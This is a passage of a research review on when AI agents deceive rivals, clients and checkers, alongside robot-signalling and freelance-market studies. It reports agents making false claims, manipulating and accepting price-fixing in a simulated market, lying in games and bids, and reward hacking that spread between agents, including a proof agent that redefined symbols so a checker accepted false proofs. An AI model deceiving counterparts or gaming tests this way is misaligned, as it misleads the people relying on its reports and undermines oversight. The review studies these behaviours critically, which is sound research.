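To test the judge, one of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand. The judge's labels matched the researcher's on 46 of them, but most of the emails were harmless, and the judge caught only four of the seven that the researcher considered misaligned. It also flagged one of the other 43. The researcher had written the judge's rules, so the test mostly measured whether the judge applied them as their author would.

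These error rates can be used to correct the headline figure. Suppose the true share of misaligned emails is *t*. The judge flags 57.1% of those and 2.3% of the rest, so a flagged share of 12.6% implies

0.571*t* + 0.023(1 − *t*) = 0.126.

This gives a *t* of about 18.7%, but with so few test emails, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.7% to 55.7%. The correction is also rough, because the test covered the judge's reading of the text but not the comparison with the simulator's records.

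Li and colleagues repeated all three steps with judges from two other companies. The misaligned share was 11.5% with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 10.4% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. These similar results don't rule out shared errors. On the 50 test emails, all three judges gave the same verdicts and missed the same three misaligned emails.

All three judges flagged 7.4% of emails in the full set, while at least one flagged 16.6%. Most of these disagreements arose because one judge failed to list a claim that the software could have checked. When two judges listed comparable claims, the software almost always reached the same verdict. Disagreements over interpretation were mostly about manipulation, the category with the vaguest boundary. Researchers can measure false statements fairly well in simulators because simulators keep a complete record of events. A judge reading emails from a real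 market would often have no such record.

### When misaligned emails were more likely

Li and colleagues next looked for conditions that made misaligned emails more common. The strongest was a misaligned email among the rival's last five, which made the odds of a misaligned reply 1.65 times as high. This would raise a 10% chance to about 15.5%. When they compared each agent only with itself, the odds were still 1.42 times as high, so the effect doesn't arise just because some agents send more misaligned emails than others.

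This doesn't prove that agents retaliate or copy each other. Two agents arguing over a missing payment might exchange several false claims because both have poor records. Accepting a proposal to fix prices also counts as a misaligned reply to a misaligned email, although refusing would have counted in the agent's favour. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to insert misaligned emails into conversations at random.

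Low stock multiplied the odds of deception by 1.58. This result is less secure, because the ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31 under the other two judges, and neither was statistically distinguishable from no effect. In an exploratory breakdown, low stock had almost no association with false claims (an odds ratio of 1.07) but a strong one with manipulation (8.61, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 39). Manipulation includes artificial urgency, and an agent about to run out of drinks has a real reason to be urgent, so the judge may have mistaken some honest pleas for manipulation.

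Falling revenue had no detectable effect, but Li and colleagues could test this on only 196 emails. The odds of an email being misaligned fell by about 10% every 30 days, or roughly three-quarters over the year. Li and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people in repeated games tend to betray each other as a known end approaches. Perhaps agents tested their rivals early on and then settled into a routine. Bankruptcies may have removed some of the worst offenders, but the decline also appeared within individual agents.

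Li and colleagues found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of misaligned emails. They ranked twelve of the models by the profit each made running a business without competitors. The correlation between this ranking and the rate of misaligned emails was −0.07, and stronger models did not single out weaker ones. With only twelve models, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

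### Games in which lying can pay

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) directly varied the incentive to lie in an experiment with eight language models from around 2024. They preregistered the design, publishing it before they collected the data. In the basic game, the model chose A or B and then wrote a message to the other player, who hadn't seen the choice. The other player then chose A or B. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it contradicted the model's choice.

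The basic game used the payoffs of Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. If the opponent believes the model's message, the model loses by revealing its choice truthfully and wins by lying. If the opponent ignores messages, lying gains nothing. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by coordinating, so an honest message should help both. In a game that Taylor and Bergen call Nihilism, every payoff is zero. They also tried Matching Pennies with the other player choosing before the message arrived, and with a reminder to the model that "lying is morally wrong".

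Each model played each version 144 times. The table gives the percentage of plays with a deceptive message, calculated from Taylor and Bergen's counts.

| Language model | Matching Pennies | Stag Hunt | Nihilism | Message too late | Told lying is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 5 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
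| Claude Opus | 22 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 28 | 22 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 28 | 24 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70b | 49 | 42 | 22 | 17 | 40 |
| All eight | 19 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 9 |

Every model deceived at least occasionally without being told to. The best evidence that this was strategic is that the deception rate fell from 19% to 4% when the message came too late to influence the other player. Random errors should have been about as common in both versions.

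The Stag Hunt results fit less well. Among the models that lied often, all but Claude Opus lied almost as much in Stag Hunt as in Matching Pennies, even though lying should be nearly pointless in Stag Hunt. Perhaps a model that doubted its partner chose the safe option and still encouraged the partner to cooperate. Some models may also treat any game with something to win as a contest.

Taylor and Bergen conclude that models with better reasoning tend to deceive more, which seems to conflict with the absence of a link in Vending-Bench Arena. The evidence for their conclusion is thin. Across the seven models with comparable scores on a mathematics test, the rank correlation between score and deception in Matching Pennies is about 0.46, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. The two studies also measured different abilities. A weak model may not understand a game well enough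 to see that lying would help, while all the models in the Arena could at least run a business.

### Lying without permission

In Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, the stakes of a false message are military.

The agents built up industry and armies while drawing on a shared biosphere, and all of them lost if it ran out. An agent with more military units than its neighbour could attack and seize some of the neighbour's industry. With five units against two, for example, the attacker would lose two units and take up to three blocks of industry. In some versions, agents announced future attacks to their neighbours. A false announcement could catch a neighbour unprepared or prompt it to spend on defence.

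Agents made misleading announcements even without permission to lie. They deceived more often when given explicit permission, mainly through bluffs and diversions and less through direct betrayal. When agents could see the current state of the biosphere, they lied less and depleted it more slowly.

A broken announcement is weaker evidence of deception than a false message in Taylor and Bergen's games, where the models described actions they had already taken. An agent that announces an attack and doesn't carry it out may have been bluffing, or it may have changed its mind. Bhandary and colleagues also told their agents that green energy would regenerate the biosphere, when it only slowed the damage. An agent that repeated this to a neighbour would be making an honest mistake.

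### Agents that trade for people

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents represented real people in a friendlier market. Employees in six of the company's offices each brought in a book to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Each employee's Claude agent then pitched, haggled and made deals with the other agents.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Participants ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with their agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. If two agents each believe their person would prefer a swap, and each has an independent 61% chance of being right, the swap suits both people only about 37% of the time. Perfect honesty between the agents would not solve this, because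 an agent can't truthfully report a preference it doesn't know.

Project Swap is not evidence of low deception, because its main findings concern matching and bargaining, and an agent can trade well while exaggerating how reluctant its owner is to part with a book. The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier market in which agents bought and sold employees' belongings with no human intervention once trading had started. One participant asked for an agent that would haggle like an unlucky cowboy who badly needed whatever was for sale. The agent's hard-luck story would be false, but it would hardly deceive anyone who recognized the act. A judge that read only the text might still flag it as manipulation.

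Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents. The selling agents in Tang and colleagues' 2026 market are a better example of restraint. They seldom contradicted their own evidence under four of the five language models.

### Why the rates differ

The settings differ in several ways at once.

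| Setting | Conflict of interest | Repetition | Can the receiver check? | Instructions about honesty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench Arena | Partial | A simulated year | Payments easily, past transfers poorly | None found | 8% of emails had a false claim |
| Matching Pennies | Complete | One round | Not before choosing | None, or a reminder that lying is wrong | 19% deceptive, or 9% with the reminder |
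| Stag Hunt | Little | One round | Not before choosing | None | 15% deceptive |
| Sustainability game | Strong, but with a shared biosphere | Many turns | Past announcements, in some versions | Permission to lie, in some versions | Deception with and without permission |
| Project Swap | Mild | Many possible trades | Owners' tastes are private | Trading instructions varied in re-runs | Trade limited by missing information |

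The percentages aren't directly comparable because every play of Matching Pennies gave the model a chance to lie about its choice, while many business emails make no factual claim. Li and colleagues found factual claims in 877 emails. If those include all 211 emails with false claims, about 24% of the emails that made a factual claim made a false one. By that measure, the vending agents were no more truthful than the models in Matching Pennies, though more of their false statements were probably mistakes.

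Conflict of interest alone explains less deception than theory would suggest. When Taylor and Bergen replaced Matching Pennies, where the players' interests conflict, with Stag Hunt, where they largely align, deception fell only from 19% to 15%. Moving the message to a point where it could no longer influence the other player reduced deception much more. Whether a lie can work may therefore affect models' behavior more than whether it is needed.

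Instructions also affect how often agents deceive, but the effect varies by model. The reminder that lying is wrong eliminated deception by GPT-4 Turbo but only reduced it from 49% to 40% for Llama 3 70b. The vending agents had the goal of making a profit and apparently no rule about how to treat rivals, so a similar reminder might have reduced their deliberate lies. It would do less to prevent false claims that came from poor records.

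Checking should deter deliberate lies too, as automatic checks did for Grok in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment. It is therefore hard to explain why false payment claims persisted in the Arena, unless the agents were mistaken or didn't expect their rivals to check. Tang and colleagues' sellers, by contrast, had a real output record in front of them when they wrote, so part of the difference between these markets may be how easily an honest sender could get its facts right.

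Repeated dealings might explain why misaligned emails became rarer over the simulated year, since an agent with a continuing relationship has more to lose from being caught. But every business in the Arena faced the same one-year horizon, so the data can't distinguish this explanation from agents settling into a routine. In Project Swap, unlike in the simulations, the people behind the agents were colleagues. This may have further restrained deception, but it is unknown whether an agent takes its owner's reputation at work into account.

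The choice of language model may matter more than any of these conditions. In the Arena, the share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% for one model to 38.1% for another, and in Matching Pennies deception ranged from 0% to 49%. Anthropic likewise found that an agent's model influenced its negotiating results more than its instructions did. But Li and colleagues found that misalignment rates varied more than four times as much between models from the same company as between the companies' averages. Some models sent as few as 21 emails, which exaggerates the variation, but a receiver still learns little about an agent's honesty from knowing which company made its model.

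## Does selecting agents for winning make them more deceptive?

Some language models mislead their rivals far more often than others, so keeping the winners and dropping the losers could change how honest the remaining agents are. Researchers have studied such selection in evolving robots, in language models trained on the messages that audiences preferred, and in bidding agents that revised their own instructions. Selection often made agents more deceptive, though the evidence from language models is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. When robots shared the rewards of success, they evolved honest signals.

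### Robots that advertised or hid food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved simulated robots that searched a three-metre-square arena for food. A food source and a poison source both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only from very close. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not itself lower a robot's score, but attracting others to the food did, because only eight of the ten robots in a colony could feed at once.

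Each robot had 30 genes, which set the connections in a small neural network that controlled its movement and its light. The genes were random at first, so blue light had no meaning at the start. Floreano and colleagues bred 100 colonies for 500 generations under four conditions, repeating each 20 times. The robots in a colony were either clones or unrelated, and the parents of the next generation came either from the best 20% of individual robots or from the best 20% of colonies.

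| | Best colonies reproduce | Best individuals reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Honest signals | Honest signals |
| Unrelated robots | Honest signals | Deceptive signals |

When the best colonies of clones reproduced, 12 of the 20 populations evolved to light up near the food and to approach blue light. The other eight lit up near the poison, and seven avoided blue light. Both systems were honest, but the food signal worked better, with an average score of 260 compared with 197 for the poison signal. No population switched systems in the last 200 generations, because a change in either the signal or the response would have ruined communication.

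Unrelated robots selected as individuals lit up away from the food. In 17 of the 20 populations, other robots still tended to approach the light, and colonies scored worse than those whose lights the researchers had disabled. An unrelated robot that signals where food is helps rivals whose offspring will compete with its own. Either using clones or selecting whole colonies was enough to make signals honest, because a clone's signal helps robots with the same genes, and under colony selection a robot reproduces only if its colony does well.

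The robots probably followed misleading light because light had once helped them find food. At first they flashed blue light at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so more of their light came from near the food. Robots therefore evolved to approach blue light, and only then could a robot gain by lighting up away from the food.

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) measured this process in unrelated robots selected as individuals. Their index of information ran from 0, when the direction of blue light was unrelated to the direction of the food, to 1, when the relation was perfectly predictable. The index peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16, then fell until about generation 46 as robots evolved to keep their lights off near food.

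The light never stopped carrying information about food, though, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end. Mitri and colleagues explain that when the light is less informative, other robots pay less attention to it, so a robot loses less by lighting up at the food. Selection against revealing food therefore weakens as the light becomes less informative, much as checking becomes less worthwhile when lies are rare. The evidence for this explanation is modest, because the strength of selection was significantly related to the robots' attraction to light in only 11 of the 20 populations. The result was a very mixed population, in which 61.5% of robots never lit up near food during the last ten generations and 11.2% did so more than half the time.

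A robot that emits no light at the food hides information, while one that lights up elsewhere may be actively misleading others. The 2007 paper emphasized deception and the 2009 paper emphasized concealment, although the robots in both did some of each. Blue light may have remained an honest signal by Searcy and Nowicki's standard, since following it apparently still helped a little.

A later experiment, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011), again found that highly related robots signaled reliably and unrelated ones did not. How often the robots signaled was a poor guide to how reliable their signals were.

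Language models are much more flexible than these robots. Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020), in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, point out that evolved robot signals are few and simple, and that they stay fixed once evolution stops. A robot can't switch to a new deceptive signal when others stop responding to its light. The robot experiments are therefore good evidence about when selection favours honesty, but not about how elaborate an agent's deception could become.

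### Mimicry that helps communication begin

The robots' communication began by accident, when lights gathered where the food was. Without such a start, communication may never arise. In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) simulated agents that could move and turn on lights but at first did neither. The agents had no incentive to lie, yet communication never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations. It could emerge if the agents already lit up at food or moved towards lights.

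Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, asked whether mimicry could get communication started. They first showed why selection can fail to find a useful code. Suppose a speaker knows which of five equally likely states is true. It can either signal or do other work that earns the pair 0.5. The pair also earns 1 if the listener guesses the state. A pair that never signals averages 0.5 from work and 0.2 from lucky guesses, or 0.7 in total. Perfect signaling would earn 1. But a partly learned code that lets the listener guess correctly 60% of the time earns only 0.6, so selection eliminates it before it can improve.

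To get past this obstacle, the speaker and the listener may both have to change at once. If each has a 1% chance of changing in the right way, both do so together only once in 10,000 tries. But if the environment already produces a useful signal, the listener can first learn to respond to it. The speaker then needs only one lucky change, copying the signal, which has a 1% chance of happening.

Cope and McBurney tested the idea with two agents that collected resources on a grid. Both agents had to stand on a resource's square to collect it, and they shared the reward. Resources sometimes gave off signals, and in some versions the agents could produce the same signals. An agent that had learned to approach a resource's signal might also approach a partner that copied the signal.

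The ability to copy helped agents that evolved, but only three of ten runs in each condition succeeded, so this result is based on six runs. In a harder version, agents learned during training and every run succeeded. Agents that could copy one of the resources' five signals averaged a final reward of 11.9. Agents that could copy none averaged 9.8, though their results varied widely, and agents that could copy all five averaged 8.5.

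Copying became common as rewards began to rise and declined once they levelled off. By then it may have been a nuisance, because an agent couldn't tell whether a copied signal came from its partner or a resource. Imitating a trusted signal is deceptive only when the imitator gains from the receiver's mistake. These agents couldn't gain that way because they shared every reward.

### Training language models to win

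El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, selected messages instead of robots. Language models wrote competing versions of sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. A simulated audience of 20 characters, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between the versions of each message. Some of the characters were from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

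El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with two methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* trained a model to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. *Text feedback* also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of the competing messages. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new material, and El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the messages for several kinds of harm.

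According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, while the harms are relative increases, mostly from a low base. The sales figure therefore means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests, not that customers bought more, since each had to choose one of two pitches.

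| Task | Reported gain | Reported increase in harm | Messages flagged, before and after | Gain in the run with that harm | Change in harm with a second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 points | Deceptive marketing, 14.0% | 2.28%, 2.60% | 5.9 points | +46.7% |
| Elections | 4.9 points | Disinformation, 22.3% | 5.70%, 6.97% | 2.4 points | −12.0% |
| Social media | 7.5 points | Disinformation, 188.6% | 1.66%, 4.79% | 7.5 points | +77.4% |

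Only the social media figures come from a single training run. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation, although Qwen gained only 2.4 points in that run. Both sales figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods.

The sales result is also the least reliable. GPT-4o judged each set of messages three times. In two passes, it flagged the same share of pitches, 2.54%, from the trained and untrained models, so the whole 14% increase comes from the other pass. The social media result is much more reliable, because in every pass GPT-4o flagged less than 2% of posts before training and more than 4.6% afterwards.

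The test for disinformation checked only for numbers missing from the source. For example, one post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, while the article's figure was at least 78. The test would have missed a false claim without numbers, such as an invented endorsement. The test for deceptive marketing was broader. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material.

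El and Zou looked at five kinds of harm in each of the two models, and nine of the ten comparisons showed an increase. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts. After text feedback, the posts won more often, but the share flagged as disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Results also changed when El and Zou replaced the characters with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, populist language and deceptive marketing still increased, but election disinformation didn't. Competition therefore doesn't increase every kind of falsehood, and which kinds it increases depends partly on the audience.

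A small advantage can make a rare falsehood more common. Suppose 2% of pitches contain a false claim, and such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. Then 2.4% of the winning pitches contain a false claim. If a model learned to match the winners exactly and repeated the process ten times, the share would reach about 11%. But if the audience spotted one false claim in six and rejected those pitches, false pitches would win only half of their contests and have no advantage. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they had little basis for spotting false claims.

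This may explain the results, but El and Zou didn't isolate the effect of the false claims. Audiences may have preferred vivid, specific writing, and the models may have invented details to provide it. People also found the trained model's pitches more persuasive, preferring Llama's pitches after text feedback to its earlier ones in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result.

### Bidding agents that revised their own instructions

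In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, six language models competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor. The client saw only what the bidders wrote, while the auditor compared their statements with their private profiles. In one scenario, a clothing brand needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days, and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. The client had instructions to consider whether each bidder had promised to meet the requirements.

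The table gives the results before and after an agent reflected on a contest and revised its instructions, which originally said nothing about deception.

| Language model | Win rate, before and after | Contests with a falsehood | Turns with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8%, 44% | 88%, 94% | 52%, 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4%, 20% | 84%, 92% | 40%, 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2%, 32% | 88%, 92% | 44%, 56% |
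| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 94%, 98% | 64%, 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10%, 40% | 86%, 90% | 36%, 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4%, 36% | 90%, 96% | 54%, 70% |

With explicit permission to deceive, the models made false statements in 90–98% of contests both before and after revision, and their win rates rose from 0–12% to 24–56%.

Every model became more successful and more deceptive after the revision, but the agents had already made false statements in most contests. It is unclear how much the extra falsehoods helped. On average, win rates rose from 6% to 37%, while the share of turns with a falsehood rose only from 48% to 63%. The agents may also have learned to address the client's needs more directly. To separate the two effects, Ying and colleagues would have needed agents that improved their pitches without adding lies.

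The low starting win rates are also puzzling. They match the results of contests in which each bidder made a single proposal. In those contests, the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 16%, even though the client was instructed to name one of them the winner. Agents taking contracts from their rivals therefore can't fully explain the increase.

At least some of the falsehoods were deliberate. In a smaller test where deception was allowed, Gemini explicitly chose deception in its reflections in 80% of turns after neutral revision, and Qwen did so in 60%. When asked to assess their own statements, these agents identified all the deception the auditor found. After guidance that encouraged deception, Gemini recognized only 67% of its own deception and Qwen 70%.

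That smaller test used ten scenarios and three language models, and compared three kinds of guidance. One group of agents revised its instructions freely, a second was encouraged to deceive, and a third was told not to lie because "being caught will ruin your reputation". That warning was false, because clients had no way to learn about a bidder's past lies.

Agents could win with honesty guidance, and Gemini won every contest with it. But about 40% of the guided agents' turns still contained a falsehood. With the guidance, Gemini and Kimi made more than five distinct false claims per contest, compared with about 3.7 after neutral revision. Ying and colleagues interpret this as honest agents needing more intense rhetoric, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

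They also tested whether a strategy learned in one scenario worked in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every contest with deception guidance, while Qwen won 67% with honesty guidance. Deceptive strategies may well transfer more easily, because they let a bidder promise whatever a client asks for, while an honest pitch depends on what the bidder can do. But this experiment compared more deceptive bidders with less deceptive ones, so it is weak evidence of how an honest bidder would do.

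Even if lying helps one bidder, it can't help all of them at once. In debates between two bidders, permission to deceive raised the average number of false claims per bidder from about 3.3 to 4.3. Only one bidder could win the contract, so any gain for one came at the other's expense, and the client had more false claims to deal with.

A single revision by one bidder can't show that deception is evolutionarily stable. An honest bidder that joined a population of deceivers would probably fail in this arena, because clients never discover who misses a deadline, but it might succeed if clients could remember broken promises. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture the effects of long-term reputation.

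### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied this with programming tasks that included a faulty test. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

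Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, every agent could read a file that listed its teammates' submissions and whether each had been accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the file was still empty, so they can't have been copying teammates. Vaid found that the gap was explained by one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that a submission would be accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

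Teammates' examples also had a large effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Seeing a cheat rejected did little to prevent cheating, so the agents weren't simply copying whatever succeeded. A failed cheat may still have given them the idea, or suggested that others didn't take the rule seriously.

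Cheating on a task is different from deceptive signaling. The teammates could read the cheating code, so it didn't necessarily mislead them, but it would mislead someone who took the test result as evidence that the code worked. An agent that exploited the test and said so would be cheating without deceiving anyone. Vaid's results therefore show how quickly cheating can spread, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents lie to competitors.

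Sometimes a cheat is also a deceptive signal. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One discovered that it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make an unproven statement trivially true without changing its text. The proof checker accepted the result. Other agents then found the false proofs while looking for good techniques in a shared library. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or objected in some other way, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

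Agents that adopt a cheat may already have been looking for one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility about agents that shared exploits on a message board, because they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. This explanation is less likely for Vaid's results, because the agents that followed a teammate's example rarely cheated alone.

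### What moved selection towards honesty?

Of the factors that might keep signals honest, shared fate has the best evidence. Floreano and colleagues changed only the robots' relatedness and the level of selection, and repeated each combination 20 times. Honest signals evolved whenever the robots shared either their genes or the rewards of success. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* similarly concludes that, in general, a swarm performs better when each robot's interests are more closely aligned with the group's.

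For AI agents, a shared reward encourages honesty towards the receiver only if the receiver shares it too. A buyer and a seller that run on the same language model are still unlike the cloned robots if the developer trains the seller only to increase sales, because the buyer's losses don't affect which behaviour the training reinforces. Training the seller on how satisfied buyers are months later would be closer to selecting whole colonies. But sharing rewards within a team gives its members a reason to be honest only with each other. The robots never exchanged signals with rival colonies, so the experiment doesn't show whether a cooperative team would deceive outsiders.

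The evidence about checks is less direct. El and Zou's audiences and Ying and colleagues' clients had no independent way to test a claim, so a convincing falsehood could do as well as the truth. Neither experiment tested better-informed receivers, so neither shows how much difference checking makes. Vaid's experiment shows that a bad check can make things worse, because many more agents broke the rules to pass the visible tests once they knew that passing was enough for acceptance. Selecting agents by whether they pass a check favours honesty only if honest agents are more likely to pass than cheating ones.

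None of these selection experiments properly tested repeated dealings. The robots couldn't recognize each other, the simulated audiences had no history with the models, and the clients never saw whether the winning bidder delivered. Misaligned emails became rarer during the simulated year in Vending-Bench Arena, but repeated dealings may not have been the reason. A better test would let customers return to sellers they trusted and train the sellers on profits from many sales, so a lie that won the first sale could lose later ones.

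## What happens when AI makes once-costly human signals cheap?

AI can make a message less informative without making it false. In 2023, a client on Freelancer.com wanted part of a web page to scroll sideways and suggested a way to activate the feature. One applicant used an AI tool that wrote a letter from the job post. The letter restated the problem correctly, then presented the client's suggestion as "my solution". In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) scored letters from 0 to 1 by how closely their wording matched the post. This letter scored 0.54, about five times the average before the tool existed.

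Before AI, an applicant had to read the job post to write a cover letter tailored to it, which was easier or more worthwhile for people suited to the job. AI lets anyone tailor a letter with almost no effort, which removes that difference. An employer who still takes a tailored letter as evidence of careful reading may be deceived, even if every sentence in it is true. Once employers stop trusting these letters, they lose a way to find good workers.

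### What a tailored proposal was worth

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this loss using 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. Workers on the site apply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, rate proposals on nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker understood the task. The other four concerned general qualities, such as clear English. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application.

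Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, that time averaged about a minute and a half. Even this could deter some applicants, because the expected reward was small. A job attracted 29 applications on average, and in Galdin and Silbert's model employers filled about 41% of jobs, so the average application brought in only about $1.60.

A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved the worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs that paid $30 to $250. The benefit came from tailoring the proposal to the job, since its general qualities made no detectable difference. The same worker's proposals scored higher when the worker spent longer on them, so proposals gave employers some evidence of effort they couldn't see. Workers who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

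In April 2023, Freelancer.com launched its own AI tool for writing proposals. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. By the spring and summer of 2024, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher was worth only as much as a $15 lower price. Scores no longer predicted five-star ratings, but effort still did. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

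Unlike the Gemini sellers' product descriptions, the proposals did not all become alike. Their scores varied more than before, but the differences gave little information about the workers. Applications per job also more than doubled, to 63, and each was less than half as likely to succeed as before. This gives workers even less reason to spend time on any one application.

### A simulated market without written signals

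These before-and-after comparisons can't isolate the effect of losing the signal, because AI also changed how programmers work and perhaps which jobs employers outsource. Galdin and Silbert therefore fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT and used it to simulate a market without written proposals. Employers in that market could see only prices and a few other details, such as a worker's reputation and country.

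Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, perhaps because they could earn more elsewhere, so they lost jobs to cheaper rivals when they couldn't show their ability. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost saw the largest fall in their chances of being hired, at 24%. Their reputations could not make up for the lost signal, because the details employers could see explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

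The average winning price fell by 5%. Workers' total earnings after costs fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent time on proposals. Employers gained slightly because lower prices made up for hiring weaker workers. The harm therefore fell mainly on good workers, whom employers could no longer recognize.

The simulation is not a forecast, because it removes written signals completely, while real proposals in 2024 still had more than half of their earlier value to employers. It also doesn't let employers respond by interviewing more applicants. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability largely from the effort workers put into applications, so the model would underestimate an excellent programmer who hated writing proposals.

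### Why the estimates of harm differ

Cui and colleagues looked more closely at the launch of the platform's tool, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool. It made letters much more tailored, and workers whose letters had been generic benefited most from access.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer privately contacting an applicant) weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool, so people who still wrote their own letters probably lost some of the benefit of tailoring, although some of them may have used ChatGPT. Employers who had hired before discounted tailoring more than those who had not. Employers also relied more on reputation, and its link with callbacks strengthened by 22%.

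The table compares these results with those of Galdin and Silbert. The observed changes in their data are differences between the periods before and after ChatGPT's release.

| Outcome | Galdin and Silbert, observed | Galdin and Silbert, simulated | Cui and colleagues, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a better-written application | Fell from $26 to $15 | None left | Link with callbacks fell 52% |
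| Share of jobs filled | 3% lower | 1.5% lower | No clear change |
| Average winning price | 5% lower | 5% lower | No clear change |
| Ability of hired workers | Not measured | Lower | Not measured |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Even in the simulation, the share of jobs filled hardly changes, because employers who can't identify the best applicant usually hire someone else. Cui and colleagues had no direct measure of the hired workers' ability, so they could have missed a shift towards weaker workers. But they found that workers completed as many jobs as before, which is some evidence against a large decline in ability.

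The disagreement over prices is clearer. The fall in prices in Galdin and Silbert's data matches their simulation, but this may be a coincidence, because the prices that all applicants asked for fell almost as much. Timing may also explain some of the difference. Cui and colleagues covered only the first five months after the launch, when applicants used the tool for 17% of letters and employers could rely on reputations instead of letters. But if reputations reveal as little about ability as Galdin and Silbert estimate, relying on them would keep jobs filled without helping employers find the best workers.

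Experiments can measure errors of judgment more directly, because the researchers know who the experts are. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) asked job candidates and entrepreneurs to write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then had employers and investors judge the writers' expertise. The evaluators' errors were 4–9% larger when the writers could use ChatGPT. This result isn't directly comparable with the 52% that Cui and colleagues found, which describes how much employers relied on one signal rather than how accurate their judgments were.

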